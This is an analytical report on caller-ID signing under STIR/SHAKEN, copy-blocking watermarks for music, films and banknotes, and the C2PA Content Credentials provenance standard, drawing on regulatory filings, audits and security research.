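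The FCC's proposed rules, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (May 2026), cited this decline as a sign that the problem might be getting worse. But the share had already recovered to 44.4% by the end of 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. More than 550 carriers joined the signing system that year, most of them between June and September, after the FCC required carriers to sign with their own certificates. That may explain some of the recovery.

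### Valid signatures on fraudulent calls

In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had signed 3,978 spoofed robocalls with A-level attestation. The calls used an AI-generated voice that imitated President Joe Biden. Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that the customer had a right to the numbers it used. The signatures were valid, so carriers further along the call path could not have detected the spoofing by checking them.

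Estimates of how often this happens vary widely:

- TNS reports that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls in the first half of 2026 carried level A.
- The American Bankers Association studied 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half carried level A or B.
- Numeracle, which sells identity checks on callers, told the FCC in 2025 that 48% of illegal calls carried level A. Some of those signatures may have been correct, because an illegal call need not be spoofed.
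- TransNexus lists the ten carriers whose signed calls include the highest percentage of robocalls. In August 2026 they gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed, down from 89.4% in September 2025.

In the August 2026 table, a call signed at level A was about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as one signed at level C. But level A is by far the most common, so a large share of signed robocalls have it anyway. Out of 10,000 arriving calls, the table implies about 54 robocalls at level A, 22 at B and 62 at C, so 39% of the robocalls with a known level had an A. The level is useful to software that weighs it with other evidence, but a person answering the phone can't rely on it to rule out a robocall.

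Some false signatures come from carriers that did not intend to help fraudsters. Fraudsters can use a SIM box, a device that places calls from inside a mobile network through many SIM cards, so the carrier signs them as its own customers' calls. They also break into legitimate calling platforms. In 2025 investigators traced about 45 spoofed calls signed at level A to a hacked platform, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. Resellers create another gap, because the carrier that signs the call may know only the company that bought service in bulk, which may have resold it.

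### What the signing carrier earns

The originating carrier both checks the caller and signs the call, and the caller is its customer. Numeracle told the FCC that such carriers' pay depends on "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Numeracle would gain if others did the checking, but the carriers do have a conflict of interest. As with organic certifiers, a strict carrier may lose customers to a more lenient one.

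Carriers further along the route can also profit from the traffic. The FCC believes some of them skip even basic checks on the companies that send them calls because they want more revenue. NCLC gave the example of the carrier SK Teleco. Investigators repeatedly told the companies receiving its traffic that it was a source of scam robocalls, but they kept accepting its calls.

A few carriers appear to account for most illegal calls. In calls analysed by ZipDX, a conferencing company that has pressed the FCC for tougher rules, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls and 45 for 90%. More than 1,900 carriers were taking part in the signing system at the end of 2025.

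Bad signing is more widespread than that, though. TNS found that in the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, such as those that no carrier has assigned to anyone. Smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs.

The FCC's May 2026 proposal gives two different explanations for improper attestation levels. It first attributes them mainly to the lack of specific rules on what counts as verification, but a paragraph later it calls dishonest carriers the main driver. Clearer rules would help with careless carriers, but dishonest carriers will ignore the rules unless somebody can remove those carriers from the system.

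### Removing a carrier

Phone companies run the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), which sets the rules for signing calls. To sign calls, a carrier gets a token from the system's administrator and exchanges it for certificates at one of 11 approved certificate authorities. To qualify for a token, the carrier needs a revenue form on file with the FCC, a company number and an entry in an FCC database. The policy doesn't include a check on whether the company is a legitimate business.

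In 2025 the administrator revoked the tokens of 99 carriers for not paying their fees and of another 99 for not supplying the revenue data used to set those fees. It later reinstated 60 of them. The STI-GA has told FCC staff that it has never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative for any other reason, though it has done so after FCC enforcement. Some carriers that faced complaints about improper attestation levels corrected their practices and kept or regained their tokens. To the FCC's knowledge, the STI-GA has never suspended or removed a certificate authority. Browser makers, by contrast, have driven several web certificate authorities out of business.

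The STI-GA says it is cautious because carriers often merge or file under several names, so a hasty decision could punish the wrong company. But losing a token is a much weaker penalty than losing a website certificate, because unsigned calls generally still ring. Carriers could hardly block all unsigned calls, since about 45% of the calls in TransNexus's August 2026 figures were unsigned and many must have been legitimate.

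The FCC can impose a harsher penalty by removing a carrier from its Robocall Mitigation Database. Carriers must describe there how they prevent illegal calls, and other carriers may accept calls directly only from companies listed in it. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) counts more than 11,000 filings.

In December 2024 the FCC moved to remove more than 2,000 filings that did not comply with its rules. Some of the companies quickly filed again, and a company could also have another filing under the name of an affiliate or owner. Investigators have also found filings made with stolen company identities. The STI-GA identified 52 carriers in its own system that might have to be removed, but only seven had lost their tokens by the end of 2025.

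New rules require carriers to recertify their filings every year and pay a $100 fee, and set a base penalty of $10,000 for false information, according to Orrick's *FCC finalizes rule strengthening Robocall Mitigation Database filing requirements* (2026). The fee is trivial for a company that profits from scam calls. In July 2026 the FCC proposed further rules to stop removed companies from returning.

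### Tracing a call to its source

The Industry Traceback Group traces suspicious calls back from the recipient. Without a signature, investigators have to ask each carrier in turn where it got the call. A signature from the originating carrier identifies that carrier, so investigators can go to it directly. The STI-GA says signing has made tracing faster, but it gives no timings.

According to TransNexus's summary of the group's findings, the originating carrier had signed the call in 65% of tracebacks in 2025. Signatures can also mislead. In about 1,000 tracebacks, a carrier further along the route had signed the call at level A or B, although only the originating carrier may use those levels. In some cases, the company named in the signature had not handled the call. A few carriers signed with revoked certificates.

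Tracebacks identified an average of 30 or more new carriers a month, so regulators have to keep finding new suspects as well as removing old ones.

### Calls from abroad

A gateway carrier is an American company that receives a call directly from a foreign one. If the call arrives unsigned and shows a US number, the gateway carrier must sign it before passing it on over an internet-based network. It doesn't know the caller, so it should sign at level C. This signature doesn't show whether the caller may use the number, but investigators can use it to find where the call entered the country.

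About half of all tracebacks led to a foreign origin in 2020, and fewer than 10% did in 2025. The drop may exaggerate the progress, because the figures rely on carriers' own statements about where they are based. The American Bankers Association told the FCC that most illegal calls now nominally start in the United States. The callers set up an American phone company to place the call, then connect the person who answers to a scammer overseas. Such a call doesn't pass through a gateway carrier, and the American company can sign it at level A.

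Foreign companies can also obtain their own tokens. In 2025 the STI-GA decided that a signer's location should not matter as long as the signer signs only calls from US numbers. The FCC has since asked whether it should keep foreign carriers out.

Work on recognising signatures across borders is also under way. The STI-GA plans to check the rules and backgrounds of foreign governance bodies before American carriers rely on their members' signatures. The FCC has asked whether it could act against someone who misused such a system from abroad.

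### The FCC's proposals

In April 2025 the FCC proposed a deadline for carriers still using older networks to adopt another way of authenticating calls on them. One such method sends the signature separately over the internet, and the receiving carrier matches it to the call. The law had given these networks an open-ended extension until a workable method became available, so carriers had less reason to hurry. The proposal was still pending in May 2026.

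That month the FCC proposed much stricter rules for internet-based calls. A carrier could give level A if it had assigned the number to the customer itself, or if the customer was a phone company and presented a certificate from the company that had assigned it the number. A general promise like the one Lingo accepted would not be enough. Carriers would have to investigate the companies that send them calls, and the STI-GA would have to vet token holders in the same way and report its enforcement work to the FCC every quarter. The proposed base penalty for an improper level is $1,000 per call, which would have come to almost $4 million for Lingo's 3,978 calls.

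The FCC also wants most carriers to block unsigned calls that reach them over internet connections, except emergency and other public safety calls. This would make losing a token much more serious, but dishonest carriers might respond by sending their traffic over older networks, where a missing signature is normal. The FCC raises this risk itself and proposes to forbid carriers from deliberately choosing an older network when a modern route is available. To enforce that ban, it would have to prove why a carrier chose a particular route.

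Tighter rules can also hurt honest callers. Convo, which provides relay calls for deaf people who use sign language, told the FCC that its carrier planned to give its users' calls level C. Convo feared that other carriers would then block the calls or label them as spam. It also said it was not eligible for a token of its own.

In late July 2026, the FCC still described the May package as a proposal. Under its plan, the rules would take effect no sooner than 12 months after it publishes a final version.

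### What signing was supposed to do

The FCC's first review of the system, in 2022, called it effective at authenticating caller ID, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. This was a narrow test, and Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025) reports that the FCC asked whether its next review should also consider the effect on robocalls. Two industry groups, INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), answered that illegal robocalls remained high although most of the industry had adopted signing. The second review, published in 2025, acknowledged that carriers were assigning improper attestation levels. The May 2026 proposal cites that review's warning that bad signing can cause software to block or label the wrong calls.

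The robocall problem has eased somewhat since signing began. Bercu (2025), who leads the Industry Traceback Group, told Congress that scam robocalls were about 50% below their March 2021 peak. Complaints to the FCC about unwanted calls had fallen more than 77% from over 230,000 in 2018. But complaints peaked three years before the signing deadline, and the FCC introduced its database and expanded call blocking during the same period. Nobody has separated the effect of signing from the effects of these other measures.

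Signing was also supposed to let receiving carriers learn which signers sent bad calls and treat their traffic accordingly, whatever level they claimed. The signer's identity is probably more useful than the level, because a dishonest carrier can put an A on any call but can't easily hide that it was the signer. ZipDX suggests letting mobile customers send calls from suspect signers straight to voicemail, and in May 2026 the FCC asked whether it should encourage or require carriers to offer such a choice.

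## Hidden marks in music and on banknotes

Fraudulent callers want their calls to carry the best signature available, but someone copying a song or a banknote would rather it carried no mark. Record companies and central banks tried to stop such copying by having machines look for a hidden mark and refuse to play or reproduce anything that carried it. The central banks persuaded major makers of copiers and image software to add the check, while the record companies gave up after two and a half years.

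### A plan to screen digital music

In 1992 Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to build in a system that blocked copies of copies. The law did not cover personal computers, and by 1998 people were using them to compress CD tracks into MP3 files and trade the files online. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) tried and failed to get a court to stop shipments of the Rio, a portable MP3 player. In December 1998 it organised the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), which cost $10,000 to join. *Method to Their Madness* (Levy, 2000) reports that more than 100 music and technology companies joined, while *A Few Words With SDMI Head* (King, 2000) puts the number at 160.

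SDMI's executive director was Leonardo Chiariglione, who had founded the standards group behind MP3. His *Opening Content Protection* describes the main obstacle, which was that people already owned billions of unmarked CDs and expected to keep playing them. SDMI players would therefore treat unmarked music as old and play it freely. New releases would carry a "robust" watermark, which survives compression, to identify them as new. SDMI also considered adding a "fragile" watermark, which compression destroys, so that players could detect whether somebody had compressed a new song without permission.

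| Robust mark | Fragile mark | What the player concludes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| missing | missing | old music | plays it |
| present | present | new music, not compressed | accepts it |
| present | missing | new music, compressed without permission | refuses it |

SDMI chose a robust watermark from the company Verance in 1999 and left the other half of the test for later. Until then, the watermark gave record companies no extra protection. Its only purpose was to signal, at some future date, that a player's software needed an upgrade.

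The plan needed every device maker to take part, because an ordinary MP3 player had no detector and would play the copies that an SDMI player refused. But SDMI's standard was voluntary, and a maker that added the check spent money to make its product less useful. By July 2000 only Sony had built the standard into a player, and King reports that buyers were unenthusiastic. Verance's contract with SDMI also came too late for the 1999 Christmas season, and the largest record companies did not license the watermark until March 2000.

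### The challenge and the legal threat

In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to attack six technologies, four of them watermarks, that its members had proposed for the second stage. For each watermark, contestants received one song with and without the mark, and a second song with it. They had about three weeks to produce a version of the second song that sounded the same but carried no detectable mark. They could send attempts to an online detector but could not examine the detector itself. SDMI offered $10,000 for each technology, to be split among those who broke it, on condition that they kept their methods secret.

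Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, led a team that gave up the prize so that it could publish. The team's paper, *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, McGregor and colleagues), reports that SDMI's detector accepted their altered files for all four watermarks. It notes that a real pirate would have had further advantages, including a player to test files on and no deadline.

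There was disagreement over whether the altered files still sounded good enough. Two of them, both for the same watermark, passed SDMI's own test with expert listeners. Chiariglione says that contestants broke two of the five proposals still under consideration and collected the reward.

Felten's team planned to present its paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reports that on 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, SDMI's secretary and a senior RIAA executive, warned the researchers in a letter that publishing could expose them to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. This 1998 law forbids people to circumvent copy protection. The team withdrew the paper, but somebody leaked the letter, and a website published it alongside the full paper.

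The researchers then sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF (2002) reports that the industry responded by promising not to sue them for presenting the work, and they presented it that August. A federal court dismissed the case in November 2001, and the team did not appeal. The threat had delayed a conference talk by four months but had not made the watermarks any harder to remove.

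### Why the music scheme failed

SDMI suspended its work at a meeting in Amsterdam in May 2001 and never resumed it. Members could not agree on a technology for the second stage. SDMI's spokesman told the trade magazine TWICE that a decision needed something "pretty close to unanimity", which is nearly as strict as the Kimberley Process's consensus rule. By then several record companies had chosen rival protection systems for their own download services.

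Contestants removed some of the proposed marks, and Chiariglione says that none met SDMI's requirement that expert listeners not notice the mark. It is hard to fix both faults because strengthening a watermark usually changes the sound more. The challenge did not test the robust mark SDMI had already chosen, but Craver and colleagues traced one of the four marks they defeated to a patent held by a company that had become part of Verance.

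Device makers also had little reason to wait for a better mark. Levy writes that record labels wanted nearly perfect protection, while technology companies wanted to start selling players with enough protection "to keep honest people honest".

SDMI players also had to accept unmarked songs, because almost all the music people already owned lawfully had no mark. Anyone who removed the mark from a new song could therefore pass it off as an old one. Once one person had done this, everyone else could download the clean copy and play it even on a fully compliant SDMI player. Browsers, by contrast, can warn visitors about a site without a certificate because nearly all honest sites now have one.

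The device makers' lack of incentive was probably the most serious of these problems, since even a perfect watermark has no effect in a device that doesn't check for it. Verance's next product is a good test of this because its watermark was much tougher and device makers had to detect it.

### Cinavia and the Blu-ray licence

Cinavia is an audio watermark that Verance developed for film soundtracks. Makers of Blu-ray players need secret keys to decrypt the discs, and to get them they must sign a licence with a body called AACS LA. The *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022) lists the body's founders, which include Disney and Warner Bros. as well as the player makers Sony, Panasonic and Toshiba. AnandTech reported in 2012 that the licence required a Cinavia detector in any player submitted for approval after 1 February that year. Manufacturers could keep selling models that were already approved.

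The detector compares the mark with the disc's encryption. If a soundtrack carries the mark for commercial discs but the encryption is missing, the player treats the film as a copy and mutes the sound. Cinema soundtracks carry a different version of the mark, so a player that detects it treats the film as a cinema recording and stops.

AnandTech tested this on a PlayStation 3. The detector caught copies of two Blu-ray films, one within a minute and the other after more than 20 minutes. It stopped playback of a noisy camcorder recording of a third film within seconds. The sound on that recording had probably passed through a cinema's loudspeakers and a microphone, so the mark was robust.

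But the licence binds only companies that need the keys. Ganesh (2012) argues in *Cinavia DRM* that people who download pirated films play them on a computer with free software or on a $40 media player, neither of which has a detector. If so, Cinavia stops piracy only when somebody unknowingly buys a counterfeit disc, and that person is a victim of the fraud. Ganesh gives no piracy figures, and studios may think it worthwhile just to keep copies off living-room players. Cinavia also mutes people's backups of discs they have paid for.

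The detector cost manufacturers between $10,000 and $300,000 a year, depending on how many players they made, and studios paid four cents a disc and $50 for each soundtrack. Many customers disliked the feature, but manufacturers accepted it because they could not sell Blu-ray players without it. SDMI had no such power over manufacturers, since anyone could make an MP3 player without its permission.

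Other contracts can extend the duty slightly. One agreement in Law Insider's *Secure Video Paths Sample Clauses* required new devices for a particular online film service to have detectors, but only if the devices could also play Blu-ray discs.

Wider use of the mark also creates a risk of false alarms. AACS LA lets studios put it only in films that they distribute through approved protection systems. Otherwise a player might refuse to play a film that a customer had lawfully copied to an ordinary disc.

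### Copiers that refuse banknotes

Central banks began studying the threat from colour copiers and scanners in the early 1990s. Since about 1996, many banknotes have carried a pattern of small rings that some copiers detect. Central banks have never officially mentioned the pattern, which the security researcher Markus Kuhn discovered in 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox colour copier that would not copy banknotes.

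Home computers, scanners and printers gave counterfeiters another way to copy banknotes. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, authorised a system to stop this, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) announced it in March 2004. BIS's *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* says that the Counterfeit Deterrence System prevents computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing a protected note. According to Currency News, the system relies mainly on a watermark that the American company Digimarc developed and that central banks embed in the note's artwork. Digimarc's contract runs to the end of 2029.

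The central banks have published little about how the detector works. They asked Adobe not to publicise that it had built the detector into its image editor, Photoshop, according to GCN (2004). Adobe said that other image programs and many colour copiers already had it.

BIS says that the manufacturers joined voluntarily because counterfeit money harms their customers and the public. Joining also put few sales at risk, because hardly anyone buys a scanner to copy money, and central banks supply approved images to people with a legitimate use for them, such as illustrating a book. By contrast, copying CDs was one of the main reasons to buy a portable music player.

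The law supported the central banks' request more clearly than it supported SDMI's. Counterfeiting is a serious crime almost everywhere, so a company would have struggled to justify refusing to help. Many music buyers, however, thought they had a right to copy their own CDs, and Levy doubts that record companies could lawfully stop them.

It also helped that central banks could approach the companies one by one, because a handful of manufacturers made most colour copiers and Photoshop dominated professional image editing. By contrast, in 2000 a single programmer could write software that played MP3 files, and no industry group could have tracked down everyone who did.

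Central banks have a further advantage because they print every genuine note. The CBCDG, the group that runs the system, has 36 members from 35 countries. Its members can add a mark whenever they redesign a note, and the older unmarked notes gradually wear out or go out of use. Record companies, by contrast, could not withdraw the unmarked CDs people already owned.

### Where the detectors are missing

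Nobody holding a song, film or banknote gains anything by keeping its hidden mark intact, so the mark works only if there are detectors wherever people use the item and people can't switch to equipment without them. The same is true of watermarks such as SynthID in AI-generated pictures.

Even the banknote system has gaps. GIMP, an open-source image editor, does not include the check. Anyone can read and change open-source code, so a user could delete the detector, and publishing the detector's code would help counterfeiters learn what it looks for.

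Putting detectors everywhere creates a related problem, because each one lets an attacker test whether a mark is still there. Kuhn found the rings on the euro note with just a copier that would not copy it. Felten's team had only three weeks with an online detector, whereas the owner of a Blu-ray player can test altered films for years. Keeping the method secret can slow attackers down, but it can't be the main defence of a mark that millions of devices must recognise.

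Banknotes can tolerate these gaps better than music can. A counterfeiter who uses GIMP still has to print each note on convincing paper, imitate features such as holograms and raised ink, and persuade somebody to accept it. The CBCDG says that counterfeiting remains low overall, but nobody has published an estimate of how much the detectors contribute to this compared with the notes' other protections. A song or film with its mark removed can be copied repeatedly without losing quality, and most devices that play it never check for a mark.

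## Content Credentials, the signed record attached to media files

Content Credentials can record a file's whole history, including the camera or program that made it, the date and each later edit, whereas a hidden mark in a song or on a banknote signals little more than that a machine should refuse the item. The credentials are stored in the file's metadata, where anyone can delete them.

The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded in February 2021. It merged two earlier projects, one led by Adobe and the other by Microsoft and the BBC, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with Australian, Canadian and British agencies. The coalition published its first specification in January 2022. Google,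 OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee during 2024, according to C2PA's announcements. In July 2026 the news industry standards body IPTC (2026) listed ten organisations on that committee and more than 400 other members. Arm, Intel and Twitter, which had joined in 2021, were no longer on the committee.

Anyone can use the specification without joining, and nobody has to use it. C2PA (2025) describes its goal as "global, opt-in, adoption".

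### One photograph from camera to feed

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture, a colleague crops it in Photoshop and the newspaper posts it on LinkedIn.

1. Capture. The camera writes a manifest, a list of statements about the picture such as what device took it, when, and whether AI was involved. An AI generator does the same and gives AI as the source.
2. Binding. The camera puts a hash of the file in the manifest and signs the manifest. An outside timestamping service can also confirm when the signature existed.
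3. Editing. Cropping changes the file, so the camera's hash stops matching. Photoshop therefore writes a second manifest that lists its edits, adds a new hash and its own signature, and keeps the camera's manifest as part of the history.
4. Publishing. The newspaper can add a statement of its own identity, signed with a separate certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose and makes no judgement about the quality of their journalism.
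5. Display. LinkedIn's software checks the signature and the hash. If they are valid, LinkedIn puts a small "cr" icon on the picture, and a click on the icon shows which tool made the record and who owns the certificate.

Software reads what the signer wrote and checks that nobody has altered it, but never examines the picture for signs of AI.

### Who may sign

Checking software uses C2PA's trust list to determine which signers to trust. C2PA opened its conformance programme in June 2025, according to *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a review for the World Privacy Forum. IPTC says the programme vets products before they appear on the list. Only hardware and software products now sign manifests, so the newspaper in the example needs a separate certificate to attach its name.

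Accounts differ on how strict the vetting is. IPTC, which put its own signing tool through the programme, says the programme checks whether products follow the specification and meet security requirements. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines how the product works or reads its source code. They analysed version 0.1 of the programme, which C2PA may have tightened since.

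IPTC's guide explains how a product gets onto the trust list but not who can remove it or on what grounds. Removal is the main penalty in the website certificate system, and each browser maker can impose it alone. C2PA runs one official list, so it presumably has the power to remove signers. Software can also use its own list, as IPTC's web crawler does.

### Two audits of platform labels

In October 2025, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms were labelling AI content as they had promised. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

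In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC then used the results to work out which generators' output each platform could recognise.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | everything from Google and OpenAI, but not Meta's output |
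| Pinterest | 67% | output from OpenAI and Meta, but not Google's |
| YouTube | about 50% | everything from OpenAI, but it missed images from Meta |
| TikTok | about a third | it missed images from Meta |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | some images from Meta |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three companies' output, which would explain why both scored 67%. Meta's generator marks its pictures as AI-made using an ordinary, unsigned metadata field that IPTC designed. Instagram appears to read that field but not Content Credentials, while LinkedIn does the reverse. Google and OpenAI both write Content Credentials but use different versions of the specification, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler version. IPTC recommends that every AI company write both kinds of record.

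These audits tested a favourable case. Indicator's March files were all AI-generated and came from large companies that have joined C2PA. The results therefore don't show how often platforms wrongly label real photographs, or what share of all AI content on a platform carries a label. That share must be lower if many pictures come from generators that add no mark. Indicator also counted every label, whether the platform had based it on Content Credentials or on something else.

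### Fifteen pictures out of 6,845

IPTC also crawls websites to measure how many ordinary images carry the record. By July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reported finding it in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site, and without them the share would be about 0.16%.

The signers were OpenAI (six images), IPTC (four), Adobe (three) and the design company Canva (two). None was a camera maker, although most of the sites with signed images were news outlets, whose photographers have the most obvious use for a signed record. One of the 15 manifests no longer matched its picture, and another had an expired certificate.

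Indicator's audits started with files that AI companies had mostly marked and counted how many labels reached the viewer. IPTC's crawl instead took pictures already published on websites and counted how many still carried a signed record. Some pictures could have lost their records before the crawl, so the share that ever had one is at least 0.22%.

### How files lose their records

Most websites don't publish the same file that an editor uploads. Their software makes several copies for different screen sizes, and a delivery service may compress them again. Either step can delete the metadata or leave a hash that no longer matches the file. IPTC says that most delivery services can preserve the record if operators configure them to, but the publisher's software still has to sign every copy.

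IPTC calls the metadata "removable by design". Many tools delete it for legitimate reasons, and the people who made a file may want to control what information is attached to it. As a back-up, a company can store a copy of the manifest online and find it through a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint, a code computed from how the picture looks. Both methods can survive cropping and screenshots, but they sometimes miss a match or find a false one.

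Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the record but sometimes use it only internally, without showing it to users. He expected more of them to display it in the coming months, and the March audit suggests that some did. LinkedIn shows the icon but strips the manifest from the picture it displays, so readers who download the picture can't check it with another tool.

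Newsrooms also strip records on purpose. A manifest may contain the place and exact time of a photograph, which could endanger a source or the photographer. The specification lets editors remove only the sensitive details, but many tools don't yet support this. IPTC therefore advises publishers to delete the whole manifest and write a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. This is a sensible precaution, but it removes the camera's signature, so readers must trust the publisher's word about the camera.

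Support is patchy even among the companies in charge. Meta joined the steering committee in September 2024, but Indicator found that it still did not appear to be adding Content Credentials to pictures and videos from its meta.ai generator. Samsung introduced them on its Galaxy S25 phones but signed only photographs edited with AI, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*. This left out people with unedited photographs, who had the most to gain from a signature.

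### A Nikon camera signs an AI picture

In 2025 Adam Horshack demonstrated how to get a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. The camera did the signing itself, so nobody had to steal or crack a key. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025.

Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Golaszewski and colleagues gave Horshack's image to two checking tools that conform to the standard. Neither tool reported the revocation. Verifieddit reported the signature as invalid, but Adobe's tool reported it as valid, so someone using Adobe's tool would have had no reason to doubt the picture.

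The specification makes the check for revoked certificates optional because the only permitted method is to ask an outside server about the certificate, which could reveal what someone is viewing. It forbids downloading a list of all revoked certificates and checking it privately. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the specification therefore permits the less private method and forbids the more private one.

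### The security analysis

Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member is from the NSA, whose 2025 guidance had encouraged organisations to start using Content Credentials. The team built a mathematical model of how software signs and checks a file and searched it for ways an attacker could interfere. They also tested real tools that check files.

C2PA promises that checking software will detect any tampering with the manifest and any change to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The team concluded that the system keeps neither promise, mainly because software can accept a certificate that an attacker has compromised. It also fails three tests that the team considers essential for any such system: agreement on dates, consistent answers from different checkers, and protection of the entire file.

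The problem with dates comes from the order of signing. The camera's signature covers the picture and the timestamp covers the signature, but nothing the camera signs refers to the timestamp. Someone can therefore remove the timestamp and attach another, and checking tools will show the new date without a warning. A genuine photograph of an attack could then appear to have been taken after the event, which would help anyone who wanted to dismiss it.

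Location can be tampered with for a different reason. The specification lets a signer leave parts of the file out of the hash so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the GPS position in one of these unhashed parts. The researchers changed the position in a signed photograph, and a conforming checking tool accepted the file and displayed the false location.

Records can also expire. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, though nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

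Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea that people should not yet rely on for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures, though they don't claim to have broken its cryptography. Most of these faults matter less for a platform that only wants to label pictures from a cooperating AI generator, since an honest generator has no reason to fake the date.

C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification, released in January 2026, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. The team says that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of its remaining concerns.

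IPTC is more favourable. In July 2026 it wrote that recent versions had fixed problems found in early ones, citing a new requirement for secure timestamps as an example. That requirement addresses at most one of the team's complaints. IPTC also cites a review by American and allied intelligence agencies, linking to the NSA guidance. But that document leaves the details of secure implementation out of its scope, so it endorses the idea without testing the system.

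### Companies that certify themselves

Google helps write the standard, belongs to the coalition that certifies products against it, and sells a certified phone. It also runs YouTube, which decides whether viewers see the credentials. Other steering committee members combine similar roles. The arrangement resembles the Kimberley Process, with companies in place of governments.

The members want many products to adopt the standard quickly. A demanding certification test would slow adoption and expose faults in the members' own products. A false record mostly harms the person who believes it, who often isn't the signer's customer. Platforms also gain little from displaying a label that may lower viewers' opinion of a post. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

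Some facts count in C2PA's favour. The BBC is on the committee and has its reputation to protect, and Nikon withdrew a certificate for its own camera once the flaw was public. C2PA also publishes its specification, which allowed Golaszewski and colleagues to analyse it. But people outside the programme exposed the problems described here, from the missing labels to the signed AI image, and C2PA has no equivalent of the paid, random re-checks that worked on Gujarat's auditors.

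Golaszewski and colleagues recommend independent security audits of certified products. After Indicator's first test, Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, similarly argued for "rigorous verification" of platforms' labelling. An auditor could copy Indicator's method at modest cost by posting marked files every month and publishing each platform's score.

### The case for the standard

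The strongest evidence for Content Credentials is in the March audit, in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every image and video that came from OpenAI. The platforms could read the record the generator had attached instead of guessing from the pixels, as detection software does. The remaining failures in that test were largely due to incompatible formats, which companies can fix. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms could implement the standard "tomorrow" if they made it a priority.

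Supporters also argue that only an open standard can spread across rival companies. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded to promote the technology, concedes in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* that this path has been slow but calls 2025 a turning point. That year, Google built Content Credentials into an ordinary phone, the Pixel 10, and Sony released a professional video camera that signs its footage. Leica, Nikon and Canon also sell cameras with the feature, though Canon's system is for news organisations. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all embed credentials in what their AI generators make.

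For a long time, camera makers told PetaPixel they were waiting for news publications to adopt the system, while publications were waiting for more cameras to support it. PetaPixel blamed the standard's promoters for turning their attention to AI images. It argued that C2PA should have concentrated on real photographs, because proving that a photograph is real is much easier than proving that one is fake. IPTC's crawl a year later suggests that the cameras' signatures were still not reaching readers.

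TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026, and C2PA (2026) says the platform has labelled more than 3 billion pieces of AI content. That total includes labels based on invisible watermarks and creators' own disclosures, so the share based on Content Credentials is unknown. C2PA also doesn't say how much AI content on TikTok went unlabelled. New laws may do more than membership to increase the share that gets labelled, because they require platforms to do what they had only promised.

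### Apple builds its own system

Apple took a separate approach in September 2026 with Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) criticises C2PA-based systems for attaching the record after the camera's software has processed the image. Malicious software on the device could alter the image before it is signed, and viewers could not tell.

In Apple's design, the sensor chip signs the raw pixels. The phone collects a timestamp from Apple's servers about every 15 minutes on average, and another after the shot. The picture must have been taken between the last timestamp before the shot and the one after it. The phone stores both with the signed sensor data, much like a film negative. If the photographer later wants to prove what the camera recorded, Apple's servers check the negative, turn it into a viewable picture with as little processing as possible,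 and sign the result. The photographer can still edit the ordinary version, and anyone can compare it with the signed one.

Apple puts the same signature on every Reference Image, so an outsider can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. The threat to privacy is one of the main objections to provenance records. Kaye and Dixon note that C2PA, in its own study of possible harms, recognises that its system could make people lose control of their personal information and help to suppress speech. IPTC quotes the consultant Paul Reinitz as saying complete anonymity and verified authenticity can't coexist, but Apple's approach suggests they partly can, because a viewer learns that an iPhone took the picture but not whose it was.

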